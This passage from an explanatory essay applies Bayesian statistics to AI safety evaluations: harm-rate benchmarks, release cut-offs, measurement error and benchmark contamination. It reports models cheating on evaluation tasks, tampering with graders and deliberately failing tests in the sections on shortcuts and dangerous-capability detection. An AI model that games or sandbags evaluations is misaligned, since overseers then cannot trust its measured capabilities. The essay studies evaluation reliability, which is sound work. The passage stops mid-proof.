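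For the rarer harm, the expected numbers of harmful answers are 0.52 and 0.26, and a single one is enough to raise the estimate. So one harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the safer hypothesis in one comparison and against it in the other. More generally, the probability of exactly k harmful answers is greatest when the true rate is k / 520. One harmful answer therefore favours a rate of about 0.19% over any rate much higher or much lower. If an analyst considers every possible rate, only counts of 0 and 520 move her estimate in the same direction whatever her prior.

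Kaur reports the surprising result that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result (no harmful answers) carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. The figures, 3.8 bits and 2.8 bits, are right, but both results favour the acceptable rate. Kaur notes that a single harmful answer can support the safer hypothesis. With 520 prompts and an acceptable rate half the elevated one, a single harmful answer favours the elevated rate but is weaker evidence than a clean result only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range the harmful answer is stronger evidence, and above it both results favour the acceptable rate.

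A single harmful answer can also be strong evidence that a model is able to produce some dangerous output at all. If the testers' procedure would wrongly report that output for 5% of models that can't produce it, one reproduced success has a likelihood ratio of up to 20. A clean benchmark result has a ratio close to 1 if the output is rare, because even a model that can produce it would seldom do so.

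### How many prompts a clean result needs

Call the elevated rate p and the acceptable rate q. A clean result on n prompts has probability (1 − p)^n under one hypothesis and (1 − q)^n under the other, so its likelihood ratio is

Λ(0) = [(1 − p) / (1 − q)]^n

Suppose we want a clean result to multiply the odds of the elevated rate by τ or less, where τ is below 1. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

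n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)] ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p − q)

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The number of prompts is therefore inversely proportional to the gap between the two rates. If the acceptable rate is always half the elevated one, making the harm ten times rarer means using ten times as many prompts:

| Elevated rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
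|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts can cut the odds that a model has an elevated rate of harmful answers tenfold if the elevated rate is 1%, but it can't even halve them if the rate is 0.1%. A model with an elevated rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers 59% of the time, and one with the acceptable rate would give none 77% of the time, so we would expect a clean result from either. If the elevated rate is 0.01%, a clean result lowers a 20% prior only to 19.6%. Kaur calculates that even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%.

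The test also provides less evidence on average when the harm is rare. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average weight of evidence that a test provides for a hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. If the elevated rate is the true one, 520 prompts provide an average of 1.5 bits of evidence for it when that rate is 1%, but only 0.15 bits when it is 0.1%.

Such rates can still matter after release. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that gets a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of answering each harmfully, will produce about one harmful answer a day.

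Testers sometimes use another standard, which is that a model with the elevated rate should have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. If the elevated rate is 1%, this takes only 299 prompts. But the standard doesn't account for how often a model with the acceptable rate would pass. At a rate of 0.5%, a model would pass only 22% of the time, so a clean result lowers the odds of the elevated rate relative to the acceptable one by a factor of about 4.5, rather than 20.

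A clean result sets an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. Zero harmful answers in 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. This is useful evidence against a feared rate of 1%, but it can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

### When the trials aren't independent

All these figures treat each prompt as an independent trial, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the others. Suppose the 520 prompts consist of 52 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of 274 prompts. For a harm rate of 1% against one of 0.5%, this raises the ratio for a clean result from 0.07 to 0.25. Kaur warns that this correction is rough and recommends a beta-binomial model, which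 lets the harm rate vary from group to group. The beta-binomial model gives a ratio of about 0.16, so a clean result cuts the odds roughly sixfold rather than fourteenfold.

Repeating a prompt is an even poorer substitute for adding new ones. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an average failure rate of about 14% when models answered each prompt three times. If every answer had the same 14% chance of failing, about 63% of prompt-model pairs would have shown no failures. The actual figure was 81.7%, because most failures came from a few prompts, on which models often failed all three times. Three answers to each of 520 prompts therefore provide much less evidence than 1,560 independent trials.

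Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, but the card didn't include how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The rate per answer matters because users receive individual answers, and nobody can work it out from what Anthropic published.

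### Getting more evidence from each trial

Attack campaigns can also provide evidence about rare harms, without a larger benchmark. The formula for a clean result still applies if p and q are the probabilities that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and a safe one. A campaign counts as one trial even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each in light of the last reply. If p is 90% and q is 10%, one failed campaign has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. Matching this with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if p were 0.1% and q were 0.05%. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of safe models too, one failure has a ratio of only 0.1 / 0.15 = 2/3, and even five failures in independent campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure when q is 10%. A high attack success rate is therefore little evidence that a test is useful. Kaur recommends measuring the success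 rate on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and also estimating how often the attack works on acceptable models.

Angell and colleagues estimate rare harms directly. They first gave five small open models 313 harmful requests to show how much single answers can miss. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 1.0% of the requests when it answered once, but to 27.1% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Their method, importance sampling, needs far fewer attempts. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's harm rate.

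This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Kaur's limit doesn't apply because the testers no longer count harmful answers from the original model. But each estimate is for one prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

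### Where to put the pass mark

A developer usually has to turn the score into a decision, such as whether to release a model or delay it. Suppose that releasing a model with the elevated harm rate is L times as costly as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If the posterior probability of the elevated rate is P, releasing has an expected cost of P × L and delaying has an expected cost of 1 − P. Delaying is cheaper when the posterior odds, P / (1 − P), exceed 1 / L. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds O times the likelihood ratio, the developer should delay when

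Λ(s) > 1 / (L × O)

Quah and Strulovici, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, apply the same reasoning to a general choice between two actions. The decision-maker is indifferent at the score where the two sides are equal. Under MLR, every higher score favours one action and every lower score favours the other.

For the 520 prompts at 1% against 0.5%, a prior of 20% gives O = 1/4 and these pass marks:

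| Cost of a wrong release, relative to a needless delay | Delay if the ratio exceeds | Harmful answers that trigger a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 or more |
| 4 | 1 | 4 or more |
| 10 | 0.4 | 3 or more |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 or more |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1 or more |
| 100 | 0.04 | any number, including 0 |

The pass mark coincides with the neutral point only when the cost ratio offsets the prior odds, as it does at 4. At a cost ratio of 10, three harmful answers lower the estimate from 20% to 13%, but the developer should still delay release. At 50, the developer should release only if the model gives no harmful answers. A model with the acceptable rate does this only 7% of the time, so nearly all acceptable models would be delayed. At 100, no result on this test can justify release, because the developer would need at least 639 prompts with no harmful answers.

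### Why one cut-off is enough under MLR

The same conclusion holds for many levels of θ, provided the losses are suitable. With two actions, the losses are suitable if release is the better choice below some level θ₀ and delay is the better choice above it. Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, proved that under MLR, for any other rule, there is a cut-off rule whose expected loss is at least as low at every level of θ.

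Lehmann (1959), in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which concerns two hypotheses. If we limit how often a rule may delay models of the safer kind, the rule that catches the most models of the riskier kind first delays those whose scores have the highest likelihood ratios. Lehmann compares this to a shopper on a budget who ranks goods by value per dollar.

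For any rule, there is a cut-off rule that delays equally often at θ₀, though it may require a coin toss for scores exactly at the cut-off. Under MLR, the scores above the cut-off have the highest likelihood ratios for any higher level against θ₀. By the lemma, no rule that delays equally often at θ₀ can delay more often than the cut-off rule at that higher level. By the same argument in reverse, no such rule can delay less often at a lower level. The cut-off rule is therefore at least as good as the original rule on both sides of θ₀.

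In the three-level test of the previous section, for example, a rule that delays only middling scorers would delay 30% of weak systems, 40% of moderate ones and 30% of strong ones. A cut-off rule that delays all high scorers and a random quarter of middling ones would delay the same share of moderate systems, but fewer weak ones (17.5%) and more strong ones (67.5%).

Karlin and Rubin's result extends to more than two actions. If a developer can release a model fully, release it to vetted customers or withhold it, the best rule can have two cut-offs, with more caution as the score rises. Brown, Cohen and Strawderman (1976), in *A Complete Class Theorem for Strict Monotone Likelihood Ratio With Applications*, show that under a strict MLR and somewhat stronger conditions on the losses, any rule that reverses this order is strictly worse than some rule that respects it. These theorems don't determine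 where to put the cut-offs, which depends on the prior and the losses.

The condition on losses can fail even if the test is fine. Suppose a company wants a model to train security staff, and a weak model would be useless while a strong one would be dangerous. The company starts by treating weak, moderate and strong as equally likely. A middling score raises the probability that the model is moderate to 40%, and a low or high score lowers it to 30%. If the company requires a probability of at least 35%, it should approve only models with middling scores, so it needs both a lower and an upper limit on the score.

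### When a single cut-off is wrong

Without MLR, the scores with the highest likelihood ratios may not be the highest scores. In the previous section's example, low, middling and high scores moved a 20% prior to 14%, 8% and 56% respectively. Suppose missing a capable system is 9 times as bad as delaying an incapable one, so that delay is worthwhile when the probability that a system is capable exceeds 10%. The best rule then delays low and high scorers and releases middling ones, which no single cut-off can do.

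Out of 100 systems, 20 are capable and 80 are not. The capable ones include 8 low scorers, 2 middling and 10 high, and the incapable ones include 48 low, 24 middling and 8 high. If a needless delay costs 1, the possible rules cost:

| Scores that trigger a delay | Capable systems missed | Incapable systems delayed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 10 | 8 | 98 |
| Middling and high | 8 | 32 | 104 |
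| All | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Low and high | 2 | 56 | 74 |

With a single cut-off, the developer can do no better than delay every system, which makes the test pointless. But if the two errors were equally bad, delay would be worthwhile only when the posterior exceeded 50%, and the best possible rule would be a cut-off that delayed only high scorers. On this test, a single cut-off fails only when the developer's threshold for delay lies between 8% and 14%, the two posteriors that are in the wrong order.

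## Measurement error and scores obtained by shortcuts

The tables so far have listed the probability of each score at each level of capability. With a real test, an analyst has to derive these probabilities from an assumption about how scores misstate capability. She might assume that luck adds or subtracts a few points, or that some systems found a way to score well without doing the work. Each assumption implies its own table, and some of those tables lack MLR.

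### Errors that keep scores in order

In the simplest model, the score equals capability plus an error, s = θ + ε, and the error is independent of θ. If f is the probability density of the error, the score of a system with capability θ has density f(s − θ). The test then has an MLR if and only if f is log-concave, which means that the slope of ln f never increases from left to right. Liang takes this condition from Saumard and Wellner.

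The proof is short if f is smooth. For two levels H > L, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

ln f(s − H) − ln f(s − L)

As s rises, the logarithm of the ratio changes at a rate equal to the slope of ln f at s − H minus its slope at s − L. Because s − H is to the left of s − L, this difference is never negative if the slope never increases from left to right, so the ratio never falls. If the slope did increase somewhere, we could choose s, H and L so that the two points lay on either side of the increase, and the ratio would be falling at that value of s.

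Liang lists the normal, logistic, exponential and uniform distributions as log-concave, and the Pareto and Cauchy distributions as exceptions. The next table compares three errors for an incapable system at level 40 and a capable one at level 60. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and exponential tails on both sides. The Cauchy distribution looks like a normal one near its centre but produces large errors far more often. (The normal error has a standard deviation of 10, and the other two have scale parameters of 10 and 5.)

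| Score | Ratio, normal error | Ratio, Laplace error | Ratio, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 17 |
| 70 | 55 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 80 | 403 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 7.4 | 2.2 |

With normal error, the MLR is strict, and each extra point multiplies the ratio by the same factor. With Laplace error, all scores of 60 or more are equally strong evidence, so the test has an MLR but not a strict one. With Cauchy error, the ratio peaks at about 18, near a score of 61, then falls towards 1. A score of 100 requires an error of 40 if the system is capable and 60 if it is incapable, and with Cauchy error, an error of 60 is nearly half as common as one of 40.

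A test that adds the same five points to every system's score keeps its MLR, because the bonus only shifts f sideways and leaves it log-concave. If an error is the sum of independent, log-concave parts, the total is also log-concave. Such random errors by the model and the grader therefore preserve MLR, provided neither depends on capability.

### The normal case

If the prior is also normal, the posterior has a simple formula. Let the prior have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and let the error have mean zero and standard deviation σ. After a score of s, the posterior is normal with

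mean = w × s + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

and variance τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²). Suppose the prior mean is 50 with a spread (standard deviation) of 10, and the error has a spread of 5. Then w = 100 / 125 = 0.8, so a score of 76 moves the estimate to 70.8 and a score of 90 moves it to 82. The posterior spread is about 4.5 in both cases. Under this model the analyst is exactly as sure of herself after an astonishing score as after an ordinary one, which is a reason to distrust the model at the extremes.

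A less precise test gives a smaller w and an estimate closer to the prior mean. Vaeth (2025) proves that this holds for every score, even without normality, if the prior is symmetric and log-concave, the error is symmetric and single-peaked, and precision is suitably defined. An analyst can therefore discount a noisy test's results without knowing the exact shape of the noise.

### Scores that fall short of capability

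Tests for dangerous capabilities tend to underestimate them, because poor elicitation can hide an ability but can't create one. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) builds a model of testing on this asymmetry. The model places tests on a single scale of danger, and the score is the highest level at which any test detects the ability. Tests above the system's true level never detect it, while tests below that level may or may not. A function r(u), the test sensitivity, gives the rate of detection around each level u.

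For a system at level θ to score s or less, every test between s and θ must miss. The probability of this is

P(score ≤ s | θ) = exp(−∫ₛ^θ r(u) du)

If r is a constant k, the shortfall θ − s has an exponential distribution, apart from a cut-off at a score of zero. It averages about 1/k once θ is well above zero, so doubling the sensitivity halves the average shortfall. The density of a score s between zero and θ is

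f(s | θ) = k × exp(−k(θ − s))

Now compare two levels H > L. If s is at or below L, both levels could have produced it, and the likelihood ratio is

f(s | H) / f(s | L) = exp(−k(H − L))

The score has cancelled out. If s lies between L and H, only H could have produced it and the ratio is infinite. So the ratio stays flat and then jumps, which gives the test an MLR but not a strict one. Here is what happens with k = 0.5 and three levels that the analyst initially thinks equally likely:

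| Score | Level 4 | Level 6 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Above 4, up to 6 | 0% | 73% | 27% |
| Above 6, up to 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A score of 5 rules out level 4. But scores of 0 and 3.9 lead to identical estimates, because neither rules out any of the three levels and the exact score doesn't help distinguish among the levels that remain. If a developer's old model scored 3.9 and its new one scores 0, the difference is no reason to think the new one is less dangerous. The probability of level 8 falls from 33% to 9% after any low score, but only because a system at level 8 has more chances to reveal its level.

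The cancellation also works when the sensitivity varies. Any score s at or below L multiplies the odds of H against L by exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from L to H. How strongly a low score counts against a high level therefore depends on how well the tests cover the range from L to H. An example in Bova and colleagues has a rate of 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 beyond it, as might happen if evaluators had no time to build harder tests. Any score up to 6 then multiplies the odds of level 10 against level 6 by exp(−0.4), or 0.67. If the rate had stayed at 2, the factor would have been about 0.0003. A low score on tests with the reduced rate therefore gives little reassurance about level 10, however good the tests are at lower levels.

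Bova and colleagues also calculate how often tests would miss a dangerous system altogether. With a threshold at level 5, a system at level 6 has an 86% chance of scoring above the threshold if the rate is 2, but only 39% if the rate is 0.5. At a rate of 0.5, a system at level 10 goes undetected 8% of the time. This rises to 41% if the rate drops from 0.5 to 0.1 above level 6. They recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers, because concentrating on either leaves a gap in which a new model could go undetected.

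These results depend on strong assumptions. Bova and colleagues assume that sensitivity depends on the level a test targets and not on the system taking it, which would be wrong for a system that deliberately fails. They acknowledge that sensitivity rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. They also assume that there are no false positives. If a system could sometimes pass a test above its true level, no score would completely rule out a lower level, and the infinite ratios would become finite, with their size depending on how often this happened.

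### Errors that grow with capability

So far the size of the error hasn't depended on capability. Suppose instead that incapable systems score 50 on average with a spread of 5, and capable systems score 60 on average with a spread of 15, with normal distributions in both cases. Perhaps capable systems attempt ambitious solutions that either work very well or collapse. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(s) = (5 / 15) × exp[(s − 50)² / 50 − (s − 60)² / 450]

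For a score of 30 this is (1/3) × exp(8 − 2), so the capable system is about 134 times as likely as the incapable one to get that score, even though it is far below both averages. This is because 30 is four of the incapable system's spreads below its average, but only two of the capable system's spreads below its average.

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Probability of capability, from 20% before |
|---|---|---|
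| 30 | 134 | 97% |
| 40 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.27 | 6% |
| 60 | 2.5 | 38% |
| 70 | 796 | 99.5% |

The ratio falls until the score reaches 48.75 and rises after that. Scores between about 40 and 57 lower the estimate, and scores on either side raise it. Dominance also fails, because nearly 98% of incapable systems score at least 40, compared with 91% of capable ones. Learning that a system reached a pass mark of 40 should therefore slightly lower the estimate. The same is true of any pass mark below 45.

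If the incapable systems are the erratic ones, the problem occurs at the top of the scale instead. With means of 50 and 60 as before but the spreads exchanged, an incapable system is 134 times as likely as a capable one to score 80. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on the far tails of two normal curves, where an analyst has hardly any data, but the direction of the effect is robust. For two normal distributions with unequal spreads, ln Λ contains a term in s², which outweighs the difference in averages at sufficiently extreme scores.

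A mild form of this can mislead even near the middle of the scale. Chambers and Healy's *Updating Toward the Signal* gives an example, restated here for a test. Capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 39 to 61. Systems at 50 or above score within 1 point of their true level, systems below 50 score within 11 points of theirs, and every error within these limits is equally likely. A score of 51 is above the prior mean of 50, yet it lowers the estimate to 49.1, because the score could have come from a system as low as 40 but no higher than 52.

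Unequal spread doesn't always break the MLR. In the earlier Poisson example of a system searching for software flaws, the count with the higher average also has the larger spread, but the MLR still holds strictly. The MLR can also hold when errors are proportional to capability. If a test is equally likely to double or halve a system's true result at every level of capability, the error is independent of capability on a logarithmic scale. If the error's distribution is log-concave on that scale, the MLR holds, and converting back to the original scale preserves the order of the scores. An evaluator who sees the spread grow with the average should therefore try taking logarithms before concluding that the MLR fails.

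### When large errors are common

A test doesn't necessarily have an MLR just because its errors average zero, are as likely to be high as low, and become rarer as they get larger. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* (Chambers and Healy, 2011) proves that for any prior that has a bounded range and doesn't put all its probability on one level, there is a test and a pair of scores for which the posterior after the lower score strictly dominates the posterior after the higher one. In Liang's restatement of the theorem, the test's error can be independent of θ, symmetric around zero, single-peaked and bounded.

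Milgrom's theorem shows that a test without a strict MLR will mislead people who hold some particular prior. Chambers and Healy instead start with a given prior and find a plausible-looking error distribution that misleads anyone who holds it. So even an analyst who is sure of her prior has to know more about the error than its general shape.

Heinsalu's earlier example, in which reaching the higher of two marks was no evidence at all, has a counterpart for exact scores. Capability again lies between 0 and 1, but the density of the error is now 1 − ⅔ε for errors between 0 and 1, and a constant ⅓ for errors between 1 and 2. A score of 2 requires an error on the flat part of the curve whatever θ is, so it leaves the prior unchanged. A score of 1 requires an error of 1 − θ, which is more likely at higher levels, so it is good news. If all levels start out equally likely, the estimate is 0.58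 after a score of 1 and 0.50 after a score of 2. (Heinsalu's error always adds to the score. Reflecting the curve around zero and halving its height gives a symmetric error with the same consequences.)

A complete reversal like this requires errors that can be large relative to the differences between systems. Heinsalu shows that it can't occur if capability can take any value in an interval and the range of possible errors is no wider than that interval. Under those conditions, the higher score either allows some high levels that the lower score ruled out, or rules out some low levels that the lower score allowed. Here the errors range over 2 units and capability over only 1, so this result doesn't apply.

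With unbounded errors, the question is how quickly the tails of f thin out. The main result goes back to Dawid's *Posterior expectations for large observations* (1973). For an independent error, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density multiplied by f(s − θ). Dividing by f(s), which doesn't involve θ, leaves

p(θ | s) ∝ p(θ) × f(s − θ) / f(s)

Suppose the tail of f is so heavy that f(s − θ) / f(s) approaches 1 for every θ as s grows. In the limit, the last factor disappears and the posterior is the prior again. Let k(θ) be the largest value that the ratio reaches for any s. To control extreme levels of θ, the argument also requires k(θ) to have a finite average under the prior. For the posterior mean to return to the prior mean, |θ| × k(θ) must also have a finite average. A normal prior with Cauchy error meets both requirements. Under normal error, the ratio grows without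 limit for any positive θ, and the posterior mean keeps rising with the score.

Compromising between a prior and a conflicting score is not obviously wrong, and neither is favouring one of them. Suppose the prior mean is 50, the score is 90, and both the prior and the error are normal with a standard deviation of 5. The posterior then has a mean of 70, four of those standard deviations from both the prior mean and the score, and a standard deviation of about 3.5. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) calls this an undesirable compromise, because the posterior settles on values that no source of information supports. With heavy-tailed distributions, the posterior usually follows the source with the lighter tails, so the analyst goes back to her prior if the error has the heavier tail and believes the score if the prior does.

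The analyst usually has to estimate the spread of the error from the same data, and a Cauchy tail is then no longer heavy enough to remove the influence of outliers completely. According to *A Simple Proof of Posterior Robustness* (2023), the density of the error ε must fall roughly as slowly as 1/|ε|, whereas the Cauchy density falls as 1/ε². O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, warn that theorems about outliers don't yet cover models as complex as those in routine use.

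Chambers and Healy prove that if the prior and an independent error are both symmetric and single-peaked, with finite means, the posterior mean always lies between the prior mean and the score, even when the tails are heavy. A score above the prior mean may then raise the estimate less than a more modest score would, but it can't pull the estimate below the prior mean.

### A small share of shortcuts

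A system takes a shortcut when it earns a score in a way that doesn't require the ability being tested, such as remembering a published answer or tampering with the grading program. Shortcuts produce large errors even if ordinary errors are small. The earlier example has a prior with mean 50 and spread 10, and a test whose valid scores have an error with spread 5. In this version, 5% of scores come from a shortcut that is unrelated to capability and equally likely to give any score from 0 to 100.

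Valid scores have a normal density g(s) with mean 50 and spread √(10² + 5²) = 11.2. The density of shortcut scores is 0.01 everywhere, so after a score of s,

P(shortcut | s) = (0.05 × 0.01) / [0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × g(s)]

If the score is valid, the estimate should be 50 + 0.8(s − 50), as in the normal case. If it came from a shortcut, the score is worthless and the estimate should stay at 50. Averaging the two gives

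estimate = 50 + 0.8 × (s − 50) × P(valid | s)

| Score | Probability of a shortcut | Estimate | Estimate if all scores were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| 70 | 7% | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| 76 | 18% | 67.0 | 70.8 |
| 80 | 35% | 65.6 | 74.0 |
| 90 | 90% | 53.2 | 82.0 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50.1 | 90.0 |

The estimate rises to 67 at a score of 76 and then falls almost all the way back. Neither part of the mixture would make the estimate fall on its own, since normal and uniform densities are both log-concave. But a mixture of log-concave densities may not be log-concave, whereas the sum of independent errors with such densities always has a log-concave density.

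A developer who relied on this model would make odd decisions. If she required extra safeguards whenever capability was more likely than not to exceed 70, then among whole-number scores she would impose them only for 77 through 81. At a score of 90, the probability that capability exceeds 70 is 12%. That is still about five times the prior probability of 2.3%, so a score of 90 is some evidence of high capability, but much weaker evidence than a score of 80.

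Making shortcuts rarer raises the score at which they become a likely explanation, but it doesn't remove the problem. If shortcuts occur at a rate of 5%, a score of about 82 or 83 is equally likely to be valid or to come from a shortcut. At a rate of 0.1%, that score rises to about 95. A high score that would be very surprising from an honest attempt always leaves doubt about how the system got it.

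How far the estimate should fall depends heavily on the prior. The analyst in this example is almost certain that no system has a capability of 90. Suppose she allows a 5% chance that the new model is a breakthrough whose capability could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The estimate is then about 68 after a score of 76 and about 70 after a score of 90. The higher score no longer lowers the estimate, because a breakthrough is now as plausible an explanation for it as a shortcut. Some benchmark scores have risen quickly, so an analyst who dismisses every surprising result as a shortcut may have too narrow a prior.

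The assumption that shortcuts are independent of capability is also questionable. If capable systems are better at finding flaws in a test, taking a shortcut is some evidence of capability. Suppose capable systems take shortcuts 10% of the time and incapable ones 2%, and shortcuts produce the same spread of scores for both. A capable system is then about five times as likely as an incapable one to get a score that either would almost never reach honestly. More capable systems can also take shortcuts less often, as Astra did compared with the less capable Sol in OpenAI's honeypot tests.

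Finding out how the system got its score helps far more. Suppose testers read the transcript of a run that scored 90, using a method that detects 90% of shortcuts and never flags a valid run. If they find nothing, the probability that the system used a shortcut falls from 90% to 47%, and the estimate rises from 53 to 67. With a method that detects 99% of shortcuts, the probability would fall to 8% and the estimate would rise to 79. A second test is less useful if the same shortcut works on both tests.

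### Choosing the highest scorers

Developers often test many versions of a model and keep those that score best. This selects every version above a cut-off, which differs from interpreting a single score. In the shortcut example, systems that score at least 68 have an average capability of 63.8, the highest average any cut-off can achieve. Raising the cut-off to 76 lowers the average to 60.5, and raising the cut-off to 90 lowers the average to 51.1. Without shortcuts, a cut-off of 90 would select systems with an average capability of 84.

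Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, prove a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people select for it. Let the error be independent of the hidden quantity and heavy-tailed in the sense that when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Let the hidden quantity have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. More precisely, for some power p > 1,

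tᵖ × P(θ > t) / P(ε > t) → 0 as t grows

Then, as t increases, the average of θ among cases with scores of at least t tends to the overall average of θ, because nearly every extreme score comes from one huge error and an ordinary level of θ. Moderate selection may still raise the average of θ, as a cut-off of 68 does here.

### Shortcuts in published evaluations

These calculations matter because shortcuts also occur in well-run tests. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, encountered them in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is at least about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not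 consider any of them robust.

A simplified example shows what is at stake in that choice. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, fails 20 honestly and cheats on 30. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 50%, and counting them as successes gives 80%. Dropping them gives 50 out of 70, or 71%. If the model could have solved a fraction h of the tasks it cheated on, its true rate is

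50% + 30% × h

so the truth must lie between 50% and 80%. The figure of 71% is right only if the model could have solved the tasks it cheated on as often as it solved the rest. That is probably too generous, since a model has more reason to cheat on tasks that it can't otherwise do. Reporting both bounds would let readers supply their own value of h. Time horizons presumably magnify the disagreement because evaluators infer them from how success declines with task length, and a few long tasks can then move the result a great deal.

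A system can also benefit from a shortcut without doing anything during the test that looks like cheating. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a program grades each answer by running tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said that it no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

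Flawed tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while memory of the original solutions raises them, and together these faults distort the highest scores most. About 82 problems in the audit were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution except the one in the original project, a model that solved all 500 problems in its own way would score about 84%. A model that remembered the original solutions could score higher, but the extra points would be evidence of memory more than of skill. In practice the flawed tests will accept some independent solutions, so 84% is not a sharp boundary, but a difference of a few points between two leading models could easily come from what each had seen in training.

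## From single test items to a total score

SWE-bench Verified, like most benchmarks, reports how many of its items a model solved. An analyst can seldom write down the distribution of that total at each level of capability, but she may not need to. A theorem from psychometrics shows that the number of items solved has an MLR in θ if three conditions hold:

- A single hidden ability, θ, accounts for performance on all the items.
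- The items are conditionally independent, so that once we know θ, success on one item is no evidence about success on another.
- The probability of solving each item never falls as θ rises. Psychometricians call such an item monotone.

*A Note on Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score Variable* (Ünlü, 2007) adds the technical requirement that every success probability lie strictly between 0 and 1. This rules out ratios like 0/0 and matters little in practice. The conditions do not depend on how hard the items are or how steeply success rises with ability.

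Suppose a weak system solves three items with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and a strong one solves them with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. If we start from a 20% probability that a system is strong, the totals lead to these estimates:

| Items solved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 0.080 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.080 |
| Strong system | 0.012 | 0.164 | 0.536 | 0.288 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.15 | 0.39 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
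| Probability of strong | 4% | 9% | 24% | 47% |

Milgrom's theorem implies that a higher total supports a higher estimate for every prior, with any number of levels. *Two-group classification in latent trait theory* (Grayson, 1988) applies this result to sorting test-takers into two groups, such as those above and below some level of θ. An optimal rule based on the total can then be a simple cut-off.

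### Why the total keeps the order

Pick one item, and let p be the probability that a system solves it. Let r(k) be the probability that the system solves exactly k of the other items. It can reach a total of k either by solving this item and k − 1 others, or by failing this item and solving k others. Because the items are conditionally independent,

P(total = k) = p × r(k − 1) + (1 − p) × r(k)

Write o for the odds of solving the item, p / (1 − p). Dividing through by 1 − p gives

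P(total = k + 1) / P(total = k) = [o × r(k) + r(k + 1)] / [o × r(k − 1) + r(k)]

This fraction never falls as o rises, provided that

r(k)² ≥ r(k − 1) × r(k + 1)

The last inequality is the discrete form of log-concavity, and it always holds here. A single item has only two possible scores, so it satisfies the inequality trivially. Now add an item with success probability p to a set of items whose total is already log-concave. Let q = 1 − p, and let t(k) be the probability that the new total is k. Multiplying out gives

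t(k)² − t(k − 1) t(k + 1) = p² [r(k − 1)² − r(k − 2) r(k)] + q² [r(k)² − r(k − 1) r(k + 1)] + pq [r(k − 1) r(k) − r(k − 2) r(k + 1)]

If r is log-concave, none of the three brackets can be negative, so the new total is log-concave too. We can repeat this step for each added item, so the total score is log-concave for a test of any length.

To compare a lower level L with a higher level H, change the success probabilities from those of L to those of H, one item at a time. By the third condition, no probability goes down, so the ratio of P(total = k + 1) to P(total = k) never falls. Therefore

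P(k + 1 | H) / P(k | H) ≥ P(k + 1 | L) / P(k | L)

Exchanging two of the terms gives

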